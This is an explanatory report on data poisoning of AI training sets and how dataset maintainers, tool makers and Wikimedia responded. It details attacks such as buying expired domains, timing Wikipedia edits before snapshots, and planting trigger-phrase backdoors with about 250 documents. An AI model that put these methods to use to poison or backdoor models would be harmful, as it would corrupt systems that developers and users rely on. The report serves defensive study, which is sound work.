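# What changed in training-data security after data-poisoning research was published

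## How training data can be poisoned, and how to tell whether practice changed

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable to it because their developers train them mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning attacks predate these models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first ones to 2006 and 2008, against software for recognising computer worms and spam.

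For years, most data-poisoning researchers assumed that an attacker could already alter the training set, and studied what damage would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could get material into a real web-scale dataset at all. They found two cheap ways of doing so, told the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and recommended defences. Other groups have since published further routes into the data and lower estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. It is harder to establish what maintainers and developers did in response than whether the attacks work.

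### From a web page to a trained model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually well-documented example. The institute released the data and code along with the models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for most steps, so a reader can follow a page through the process.

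The page first enters Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web at regular intervals. The Olmo team took 104 of these crawls, the last from December 2024. A program extracted the readable text from each page. Rule-based filters then removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repetition, and anything that a language classifier did not identify as English. This left 38.8 billion of the 252.6 billion documents.

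Next came deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different page headers, left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across the collection, leaving 9.7 billion documents. A classifier trained on examples of good and poor text then scored each document for quality, and the team sampled from the pool by topic and score. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues give, sampling drops the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and includes each of the top 5% seven times. The final mix held about 3.15 billion web documents, which supplied roughly three quarters of its tokens. The rest came from academic papers, code and mathematics, with a very small share from Wikipedia.

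Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage of training on 100 billion tokens of selected and machine-written text, followed by an extension that taught it to handle long documents. Next came post-training, the later stages, including fine-tuning, that use smaller and more carefully chosen data to shape how a model behaves. In post-training, Olmo 3 learned by imitating example answers, by comparing better and worse answers, and through reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers, many of which a program can check.

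### Where outsiders can affect the data

Training data is most exposed to poisoning at the start, since the owner of a website can publish whatever they like and wait for a crawler. People can also write on pages they do not own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections and identified three conditions for text to reach the training data. The page has to accept the text, the crawler and the extraction program have to pick it up, and the text has to survive filtering and deduplication. Site owners control the first condition, crawl operators and model developers control the second, and developers alone control the third. A defence is therefore possible at any of these stages, and some routes fail without one. Advertisements also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but Graf and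 colleagues found that the main text of programmatic ads does not appear in the extraction program's output.

Attackers can also exploit how a dataset is distributed. A URL-list dataset contains web addresses with captions or labels, and each user must download the contents separately. Whoever controls an address at the time of download, perhaps after buying a lapsed domain, decides what the user receives. A snapshot is a copy of a changing source, such as Wikipedia, taken at a set time and distributed unchanged. Every user gets the same content, but a bad edit made just before the copy is taken stays in the snapshot even if editors undo it minutes later.

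Post-training data is less exposed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, describe it as usually privately curated and safe. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that instruction tuning and training on human feedback may draw on large numbers of people. Public text can also come back in after the main filtering. For example, about 6% of the tokens in the middle stage of Olmo 3's training were Reddit threads that another language model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

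### Backdoors, and two attacks that resemble poisoning

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. As a harmless example, Souly and colleagues trained models that write normally until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, and then produce gibberish. A developer who tests such a model without knowing the phrase sees nothing wrong, so the usual evaluations can miss a backdoor.

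Poisoning does not need a trigger, though. In one experiment, Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one of two rival companies, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. Anyone who asks the right question can see this kind of bias, but it may look like an opinion the model learned from unpoisoned data.

Prompt injection differs from data poisoning in that it happens when someone uses the model. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read during a task, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. The model itself doesn't change. The two attacks are easy to confuse because the same web page can poison a model if a crawler collects it for training and can inject instructions if an assistant opens it. Cleaning the training data protects only against poisoning.

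An attacker can also tamper with a finished model, which NIST calls model poisoning. The attacker may change the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) or offer a compromised model for others to build on. A company that fine-tunes such a model on clean data may still inherit the fault. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted through later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Records of where a model came from are relevant to this attack, unlike filters on web text.

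### The main disclosures, 2023 to 2026

- February 2023: Carlini and colleagues showed that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets, and that a well-timed edit could enter Wikipedia's snapshots.
- 2023: Several groups, whose work Souly and colleagues review, planted backdoors during supervised fine-tuning and during training on human feedback.
- 2024: Yiming Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor Souly and colleagues later reproduced, extended the attack to language-model pretraining by poisoning 0.1% of the data.
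- October 2025: Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.
- January 2026: Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported the launch of a project that asks website owners to feed faulty training data to AI crawlers, which is sabotage and not research.
- July 2026: Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in public comments would end up in a pretraining dataset.
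- October 2026: Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from pretraining data can survive clean post-training and reach an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools.
- November 2026: Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found output from deployed anti-AI tools, Poison Fountain's included, in Common Crawl.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The situation has changed somewhat since then, because the November 2026 finding is that people outside research are now putting bad data where crawlers collect it. But that finding is about what got into the data, and it does not show that any released model behaves differently as a result.

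### What counts as a change in practice

A defence may be recommended, available as a tool, adopted by named organisations, or shown to stop an attack. These claims are listed from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own evidence.

A published document is enough to show that a defence has been recommended. NIST's taxonomy, for example, lists mitigations for poisoning, but the guidance is voluntary and its publication does not show that anyone follows it. A defence is available as a tool once somebody has written software that others can run. Carlini and colleagues supplied patches that let the most popular downloader for web datasets check files against a published fingerprint. Showing adoption requires a named organisation and some sign that it uses the defence. After the 2023 disclosure, for example, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks. To show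 that a defence stops an attack, somebody has to run the attack with the defence in place and report that the attack failed.

The scale does not fit every case neatly, because evidence that a method works is separate from evidence that developers use it. A method can stop an attack in a laboratory while no developer uses it, and a developer can use a method for years without anyone testing it against a deliberate attacker.

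A developer may have adopted a practice because of a disclosure, or may have been following it already for the sake of data quality, copyright or privacy. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, justify deduplicating Olmo 3's training data on the grounds that models learn more efficiently from data without repeats and benefit little from reading the same document many times. They do not give security as a reason, and the efficiency research they cite dates from 2022, before Carlini and colleagues published. It would be wrong to count Olmo 3's deduplication as a response to poisoning research, even if it removes some poison.

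The distinction matters in practice because people tune a process for the purpose they have in mind. When the Olmo team found a cluster of near-identical documents, they kept the most recently crawled one, which is sensible if the goal is fresh data. A security engineer might prefer to keep the oldest, because keeping the newest lets a later copy with a small malicious change replace the clean original.

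Copyright and privacy concerns can also work against security. Maintainers publish lists of URLs rather than the files themselves, partly because of these concerns and partly because storage is expensive. The contents at those URLs can then change after publication. Blocking AI crawlers can also weaken security. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, a widely used web dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. Blocking removes well-kept sites from the text available to developers, and there is no obvious reason why it would remove a poisoner's pages too.

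To judge whether a disclosure caused a change in practice, it helps to know whether the practice predates the disclosure, what reason its maintainers gave, and whether the change matches the specific advice they received. The integrity checks match the advice well, since the maintainers adopted the implementation that the researchers had recommended to them.

### Why the evidence is uneven

Outsiders can inspect open datasets. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of three anti-AI tools and found 564 distinct documents. They then searched FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one page. Only the company behind a closed commercial model can run the same search on that model's training data.

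Most leading developers publish little that would make up for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Some of the fall may come from changes in the index, which added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. Those changes do not explain the secrecy about data, because the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, records poor scores on data in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

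Developers have a security reason to say less about their defences. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run publicly released filtering tools and so test poisoned text before posting it. An attacker cannot do this with a private filter, but nobody else outside the company can check whether the filter works, or even exists. As a result, the best evidence about defences comes from open projects such as Olmo, while the practices of the companies behind the most widely used models are known mostly from their own statements. A company that says nothing may still have defences. If a company says it screens for poison, that is some evidence that it does, but outsiders need access to the data or a published test to tell whether the screening stops anything.

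## Hashes for downloaded data and safer timing for snapshots

The clearest case of a disclosure followed by change is the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues. In the revised version, published as a conference paper in 2024, they reported who had acted on their advice.

The attacker in the study has little money, no inside knowledge, and no help from anyone who runs the dataset. The attacker can change what a few web addresses serve, but cannot edit the dataset's list of addresses or its captions.

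### Split-view poisoning through expired domains

Split-view poisoning means changing what a listed web address serves after the dataset's maker has looked at it. The easiest way is to register a domain whose owner has let it expire. The attacker does not need to know when people will download the dataset, because every later download from that domain goes to the attacker's server.

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was offering it for sale, excluding names held by speculators. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, to 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at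 least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year.

Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000 in total. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, long enough for some of the earliest sites to disappear.

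The researchers tested whether such small percentages were enough. They swapped 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-and-text model on it. They left the captions alone, as a real attacker would have to. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image in 60% of cases and made a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe in more than 90%.

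An attack of this kind reaches only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domain, and many of these datasets were years old. To see whether people still downloaded them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They excluded ordinary web crawlers by counting a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to those domains. For Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million captioned images, this rule cut 2,401 visitors to 64. Even with this rule, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Their own server returned only a "not found" error.

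They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, such as a domain that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images. The researchers had the original files for CC3M, so they examined every domain in that dataset that hosted more than ten images. One domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of files turned up two more, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded the images.

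The search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious, though it was a weaker test. The researchers had no original files to compare with, only numerical summaries of the images. More than four million domains hosted at least one image that appeared to have changed, and the researchers inspected a few thousand of those domains. A large, crude attack on either dataset therefore looks unlikely for the period they covered, but they could have missed a small one.

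### Checking each download against a hash

Against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every file. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256 is the usual one. The check has three steps:

1. The maintainer downloads the file *x* from an address, computes *h* = *H*(*x*), where *H* is SHA-256, and publishes *h* next to the address and caption.
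2. A user later downloads a file *x′* from the same address and computes *H*(*x′*).
3. If *H*(*x′*) equals *h*, the user keeps the file. If not, the user drops it.

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for the roughly five billion images in LAION-5B would take up about 160 gigabytes, while the images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. Hashes also avoid the difficulties of hosting the images centrally. Central hosting would stop split-view poisoning too, but Carlini and colleagues considered it unrealistic for the same reasons that lead maintainers to publish lists instead of images.

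Checking downloaded data against published hashes fully protects against split-view poisoning as long as the maintainer is honest and the hashes are correct. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of dataset contents as a later safeguard in case an intruder gets into the maintainer's systems. NIST has since included the hash advice in its taxonomy.

Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another face dataset, already included cryptographic hashes before the study, but neither came with an official download program, so people used scripts that others had written. Of the six most popular scripts the researchers examined for each dataset, only one could check the hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a second script.

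Prospects were better for the larger datasets, because most people downloaded them with the same program. About three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains came from img2dataset, a free tool that downloads and resizes images from a list of addresses. Carlini and colleagues wrote an option for img2dataset that checks SHA-256 hashes during the download. They also put backup hashes in public storage for the datasets where they still had original or nearly original files.

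### Which datasets added hashes

The study refers to ten datasets in some places and thirteen in others. The maintainers of ten datasets received the original disclosure, and Carlini and colleagues later added three datasets that appeared after the study's first release. Some of their notes on individual datasets describe the situation before the maintainers acted, so the table below separates what existed before the disclosure from what followed it.

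| Dataset | Released | Before the disclosure | After the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | Cryptographic hashes, from version 1.2 | No change reported |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | Cryptographic hashes | No change reported |
| VGG Face | 2015 | None | No change reported |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | None | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | None | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
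| LAION-400M | 2021 | None | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
| LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | Hashes of the address and caption text only | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | Perceptual hashes | No change reported |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC | 2023 | Not yet released | Released without cryptographic hashes |

The three LAION datasets from 2022 make up LAION-5B. Their earlier hashes covered the text of each entry, so people could use them to detect changes to the list, but a new domain owner could still serve any image at a listed address.

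Six datasets added hashes, but they came from only two organisations. LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets, maintains four. Google researchers made the other two, the Conceptual Captions datasets, and five of the study's nine authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind. The advice therefore spread less widely than a count of six suggests.

LAION computed image hashes in March 2023, a month after the disclosure. In its post announcing Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, LAION (2024) said it did this in response to the study by Carlini and colleagues, to prevent anyone from injecting false samples. It later compared the hashes with lists supplied by child-protection organisations and a Stanford researcher, which let it remove 2,236 links to suspected images of child abuse without opening any of them.

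Accounts differ on which hash LAION published. Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256. LAION describes the hashes it computed in early 2023 as MD5, an older and weaker kind, and also mentions SHA-1. The *img2dataset* documentation on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, also uses MD5 in its example command for LAION-5B.

How much the choice of hash matters depends on the attacker. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper about sabotaging the training data of image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 and warns that an attacker might pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. The warning seems too strong for an attacker who buys an expired domain, because that attacker must match a picture somebody else made years ago, and no practical method for doing so is public. It is easy, however, to make two files with the same MD5 hash when designing both. MD5 is therefore unsafe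 against a more patient attacker who prepares a harmless file and a harmful one together, waits for a dataset maker to index the harmless one, and then swaps them.

Not all makers of newer datasets followed the advice. MMC4 and OBELISC, two datasets of web documents that mix text and images, and RefinedWeb, built for the Falcon language models, all came out after the disclosure. An attacker could have bought at least 0.01% of each for $1,000. Some of the maintainers who received the disclosure were persuaded, but hashing did not become a routine part of releasing a dataset.

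### What the check costs and what it misses

Website owners often change images for innocent reasons. They may crop a picture, compress it so the page loads faster, or upload a sharper version. Any such edit changes the hash, so a user who checks hashes will discard a good image.

To measure how many images a hash check would discard from CC3M, Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files with those at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The check would have kept a third of the original dataset and discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. Almost all of the discarded images were probably harmless, since the search for real attacks on the same dataset had found nothing worse than a page of advertising.

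CC3M was five years old by then, and a user of a newer list should lose fewer images, though it is hard to say how many fewer. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images differed from the original summaries by April 2022, five months after release, and 183 million did by August. The large initial jump and small later increase suggest that many of the first differences came from how the images were processed rather than from edits by website owners. Both the loss of images and the exposure to poisoning grow as a dataset ages, so the datasets that most need the check also lose the most images to it.

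A maintainer might try to reduce the loss with a perceptual hash, which summarises how an image looks, so a resized or recompressed copy should get the same value as the original, or nearly the same. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, and checking against them would keep many of the images that an exact check discards.

A perceptual hash accepts many different files by design, and an attacker needs only one harmful file among them. Other researchers have shown how to alter images to fool these hashes. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning, and that protection without a heavy loss of data would need a new kind of defence. Until there is one, users have to choose between an exact check, which discards good images, and a perceptual one, which a determined attacker can get past.

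Neither kind of hash shows that the first copy was clean. If an image was already poisoned when the maintainer indexed it, the published hash matches the poisoned image, and every user's check succeeds. *Trainwreck* therefore makes a guaranteed-clean reference copy the first requirement and hashing the second.

There can be a gap between when a maintainer selects an image and when somebody hashes it. LAION assembled LAION-5B in the summer of 2022 and computed the hashes the following March. If it hashed fresh downloads instead of files saved in 2022, any image substituted in between would now have a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues note that the original image files for LAION-400M were not saved, so its hashes presumably describe a later download. Maintainers can close this gap only by hashing each file when they first collect it.

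### Whether users check the hashes

As of October 2026, img2dataset checks hashes only if the user asks it to, since its PyPI documentation page lists "None" as the default for the setting that verifies downloads. The developers recommend the setting to people who want to be "extra safe", and add that some of the images it drops are still good but slightly changed. They describe the trade-off fairly but present the check as an extra precaution rather than a normal part of downloading a dataset.

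The tool does compute a SHA-256 hash of every image by default and save it with the other details, but it does not compare the hash with anything. The user could make that comparison later if the dataset's maintainer also published SHA-256 hashes. The documentation's example for LAION-5B uses MD5 hashes, which cannot be compared with SHA-256 hashes. The user cannot compute MD5 hashes from the saved images either, because img2dataset resizes images by default and the published hashes are for the original files. A LAION-5B user who skips the check will usually have to download everything again to run it.

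The practice has spread beyond the original ten datasets to DataComp's CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions that researchers released in 2023 for a competition in building better training datasets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the personal information in CommonPool, describes the release as a table with an address, a caption and other details, including an image hash, for every entry. According to DataComp's instructions to participants, its download script uses img2dataset, but the instructions do not mention checking hashes. img2dataset does not check hashes by default, so participants are protected only if the script turns checking on.

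Re-LAION-5B, released in August 2024, also has hashes. *RE-LAION-5B*, a report by the German technology outlet Heise, describes each entry as a hash of the image file together with its address. LAION says in its announcement that the hashes ensure no unknown images can enter a training set built from the links, but this is true only for users who check the images they download against the hashes.

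The dataset is still in use. In May 2026, LAION's download page for the filtered English part of Re-LAION-5B showed 1,781 downloads over the previous month. That figure counts downloads of the list of image links, and some of the people who downloaded it may never have fetched an image. The page had no dataset card, the document in which maintainers normally explain how to use their data, so it gave no instructions for checking the images.

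Nobody appears to have published a count of how many users turn verification on. Carlini and colleagues could identify img2dataset in their server logs, but a request for an image looks the same whether or not the user will check the file afterwards. There is good evidence that LAION and Google added hashes and that a widely used tool can verify them, but much less evidence about whether people who train models do so. There is reason to doubt that most of them do, since verification is off by default and using it means losing some images.

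### Frontrunning poisoning and Wikipedia's timetable

Hashes do not protect against frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker makes a bad edit to a Wikipedia page shortly before a snapshot is taken, so the edit stays in the snapshot even after editors remove it from the live page. The snapshot already contains the edit before anyone downloads it, so the file's hash will still match.

Many training datasets include Wikipedia. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and larger dataset. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site, so dataset makers use the snapshots, known as dumps, that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes. Vandals constantly damage articles, but editors often repair them within minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random time is unlikely to get the edit into a snapshot.

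Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when Wikimedia would copy a given article to within about half an hour. Wikimedia began a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order, and the copying took nearly a day. Wikimedia published live progress reports, and the pace varied little from one snapshot to the next.

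They then estimated how long a bad edit would last, using all the edits to English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022. They identified repairs from phrases that editors commonly use when they undo a change. About 32% of the repairs took more than an hour. An attack succeeds if the bad edit is on the page when Wikimedia copies it. Combining the two measurements, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia.

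They calculated the figure without making any edits themselves. It is too low in that they assumed the worst for the attacker wherever the timing was uncertain and allowed only one attempt per article. But Wikipedia also limits how quickly people can edit, blocks the addresses of vandals, and would surely notice an attack on hundreds of thousands of pages, so in that respect the figure is too high. The estimate is more useful as evidence about a small attack. Someone trying to poison a few dozen articles would have had a reasonable chance of getting some of the altered versions into the snapshot.

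The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their timing is easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so the weakness matters more for languages with less text elsewhere on the web.

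### Random order or a waiting period

The attack requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes, both of which would lengthen the time needed. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to edit, or it could hold each snapshot back until editors had time to repair it.

With a random order, the protection depends on how long bad edits last compared with how long the copying takes. Editors needed 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism on English Wikipedia. Suppose Wikimedia spreads the copying evenly over 24 hours, and an attacker makes one edit that stays up for 2.5 hours. The chance that Wikimedia copies the page during that time is 2.5/24, or about 10%. The protected share is the rest:

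1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

About 90% of articles would therefore escape poisoning. The change would add little burden, since copying English Wikipedia already took most of a day. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker does not use new accounts to repeat the edit whenever somebody removes it.

The earlier estimate of 6.5% is a cautious minimum that allows for the researchers' errors in predicting the timing, and a better-informed attacker could far exceed it. The 10% that remains under a random order is a simple average that does not depend on the attacker's skill, because there is no timetable to predict. The higher figure therefore does not show that a random order makes things worse.

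A waiting period offers more complete protection. Wikimedia would hold the first copy for perhaps a day and apply any repairs that trusted editors made in that time before releasing it. It would ignore other editors' changes, since an attacker could otherwise use the wait to delete good material or undo a repair. On English Wikipedia, editors undo about 50% of eventually reverted edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so extending the wait from five minutes to a day would cut the share of these edits left in the snapshot from about 50% to 10%. The snapshot would be a day older, which hardly matters for training a model that takes months to build.

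Neither fix would catch every bad edit. Individual articles vary widely around the averages, and an attacker could choose quiet pages or languages with few active editors, where a bad edit may last for weeks. Both fixes also rely on an editor recognising the edit as bad, so a change that looks reasonable to a human reader but teaches a model something false could remain through any waiting period.

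### What Wikimedia changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues released the study. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its system for producing snapshots, but its public records do not document either of the proposed fixes.

The largest change came in January 2026. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision to publish snapshots from a new system and stop the mid-month ones. A developer confirms in another ticket there that the dumps had until then run on the 1st and 20th, the dates the study describes. By August 2026, Wikimedia was telling visitors to its download page that the dumps were monthly and to use the new exports instead of the old ones.

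Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* gives a different reason for the rebuild, which is to guarantee a certain level of service and switch off the old process. The tickets do not mention poisoning, a random order or a waiting period. At least one subtask is closed to the public, so Wikimedia may have made a security change that outsiders cannot see. On the public evidence, though, the rebuild does not count as a response to the disclosure.

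The new export process may still have altered the risk. A monthly schedule halves an attacker's opportunities, but a bad edit that gets through stays in the latest snapshot for longer. The new exports also come from a stored table of page content, which may have changed when an article's text enters the snapshot. The attack could be easier than before if that moment is now the same for every article and easy to find out, or harder if the table takes in later repairs before the export runs. The tickets do not show which is the case.

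The old system still exists. In the January ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer wrote that there was no plan to remove the job that produces the file of current articles, templates and main project pages. People who build language datasets have long started from that file, and those who still do depend on the old system.

The new exports come with better hashes. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), a developer proposed replacing MD5 and SHA-1 with SHA-256, which was still cryptographically unbroken, and then added the feature. Users can now confirm that a downloaded file is identical to the one Wikimedia published, but a matching hash does not show that the articles were free of bad edits when Wikimedia copied them.

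Even this simpler check needs upkeep. In September 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025) that the hash files for the English Wikipedia dump were the wrong size. The MD5 file was 476 bytes, compared with 124 kilobytes the month before, so it could not have covered most of the dump. Anyone running an automatic check would have had no hashes for most files, and might well have turned the check off to get the work done.

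Developers can reduce the risk without waiting for Wikimedia. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers snapshots on a schedule that the customer controls, which could make the timing harder for an outsider to guess. Developers could also use the full-history exports, which contain past revisions of each page as well as the current one, and take the latest revision that had stood for at least a day. That would have much the same effect as the waiting period but would require processing a far larger file. There is no public sign that any developer does this, though a company could do so without announcing it.

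### Why the fixes do not extend to the wider web

Most text for pretraining comes from general crawls such as Common Crawl, not from Wikipedia or URL-list datasets. Carlini and colleagues did not claim that their defences would work on general crawls. Hashes protect a user when a maintainer has already seen a good version of the file, but a crawler that visits a page for the first time has no earlier version to compare it with. A waiting period works on Wikipedia because editors patrol the articles, but nobody patrols the web as a whole. Legitimate pages can also change completely between two visits, so a large change is not a sign of an attack.

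For this case, the researchers suggest looking for agreement between sources. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites instead of one. The researchers left the details to future work because the right rule depends on how a developer processes the data and what the model is for. The approach would also discard a lot of good material, since much of what is worth learning from the web appears in only one place.

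## Why a few hundred documents can be enough, and what that asks of a defence

A developer who trains on general web crawls must find any poison among billions of ordinary documents. The fewer poisoned documents an attacker needs, the more thorough the search has to be. Until 2025, researchers who studied pretraining usually expressed the number needed as a percentage of the training data. On that view, a larger dataset offers some protection, because an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data has to write ten times as much text when the dataset grows tenfold.

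*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of whether poison in pretraining data could compromise a finished chatbot, and it used the 0.1% figure. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Because the amount of text was the same for every model, the experiment could not separate the effect of the share of poison from that of the amount.

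Souly and colleagues designed a study to separate the two and released it on 9 October 2025. It was a joint project of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

### The experiment

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual number of tokens, to vary the amount of clean text without changing the model size.

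The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers trained 72 models, three for every combination, using different random seeds.

To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so ordinary prose scores low and nonsense scores high. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The model also had to write normally without the trigger. They chose nonsense as the target behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, are hard to measure until after fine-tuning.

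The shares in this table assume 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the study's average.

| Poisoned documents | Share of the smallest model's data | Share of the largest model's data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.000065% | No reliable backdoor at any size |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Backdoor at every size |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | Backdoor at every size, earlier in training |

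The poisoned share of the training data is a poor guide to whether an attack works. A hundred poisoned documents failed against the smallest model, where they made up 0.0014% of the data, but 250 succeeded against the largest model with a share about nine times smaller.

Doubling the poison from 250 to 500 documents did not make the nonsense much worse by the end of training, but the backdoor appeared sooner. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models start to respond to the trigger after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the total is 250 or 500. That looks like a threshold, which would explain why 100 documents were too few.

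### Why the count matters more than the share

Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution. The choice of trigger probably matters too. If the trigger phrase never occurs in ordinary text, clean documents contain no examples of normal writing after it, so adding more of them does little to correct what the model has learned.

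Percentages are still useful for a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as the share of poison grows. They had no trigger or hidden behaviour in mind, only overall quality, and used larger shares of poison than backdoor researchers do. Their results roughly followed the rule

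Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the share of poison, and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers that vary with the model's size and the length of training. Under this rule, a filter that halves the share of poison divides the damage by 2^*a*, and adding clean data helps as well. A developer worried about general sabotage can reasonably think in percentages, but a developer worried about backdoors needs to count documents.

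Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers published copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training from these copies with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and the amount of earlier clean text made little difference. Models a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through training each learned the behaviour from four fully poisoned batches.

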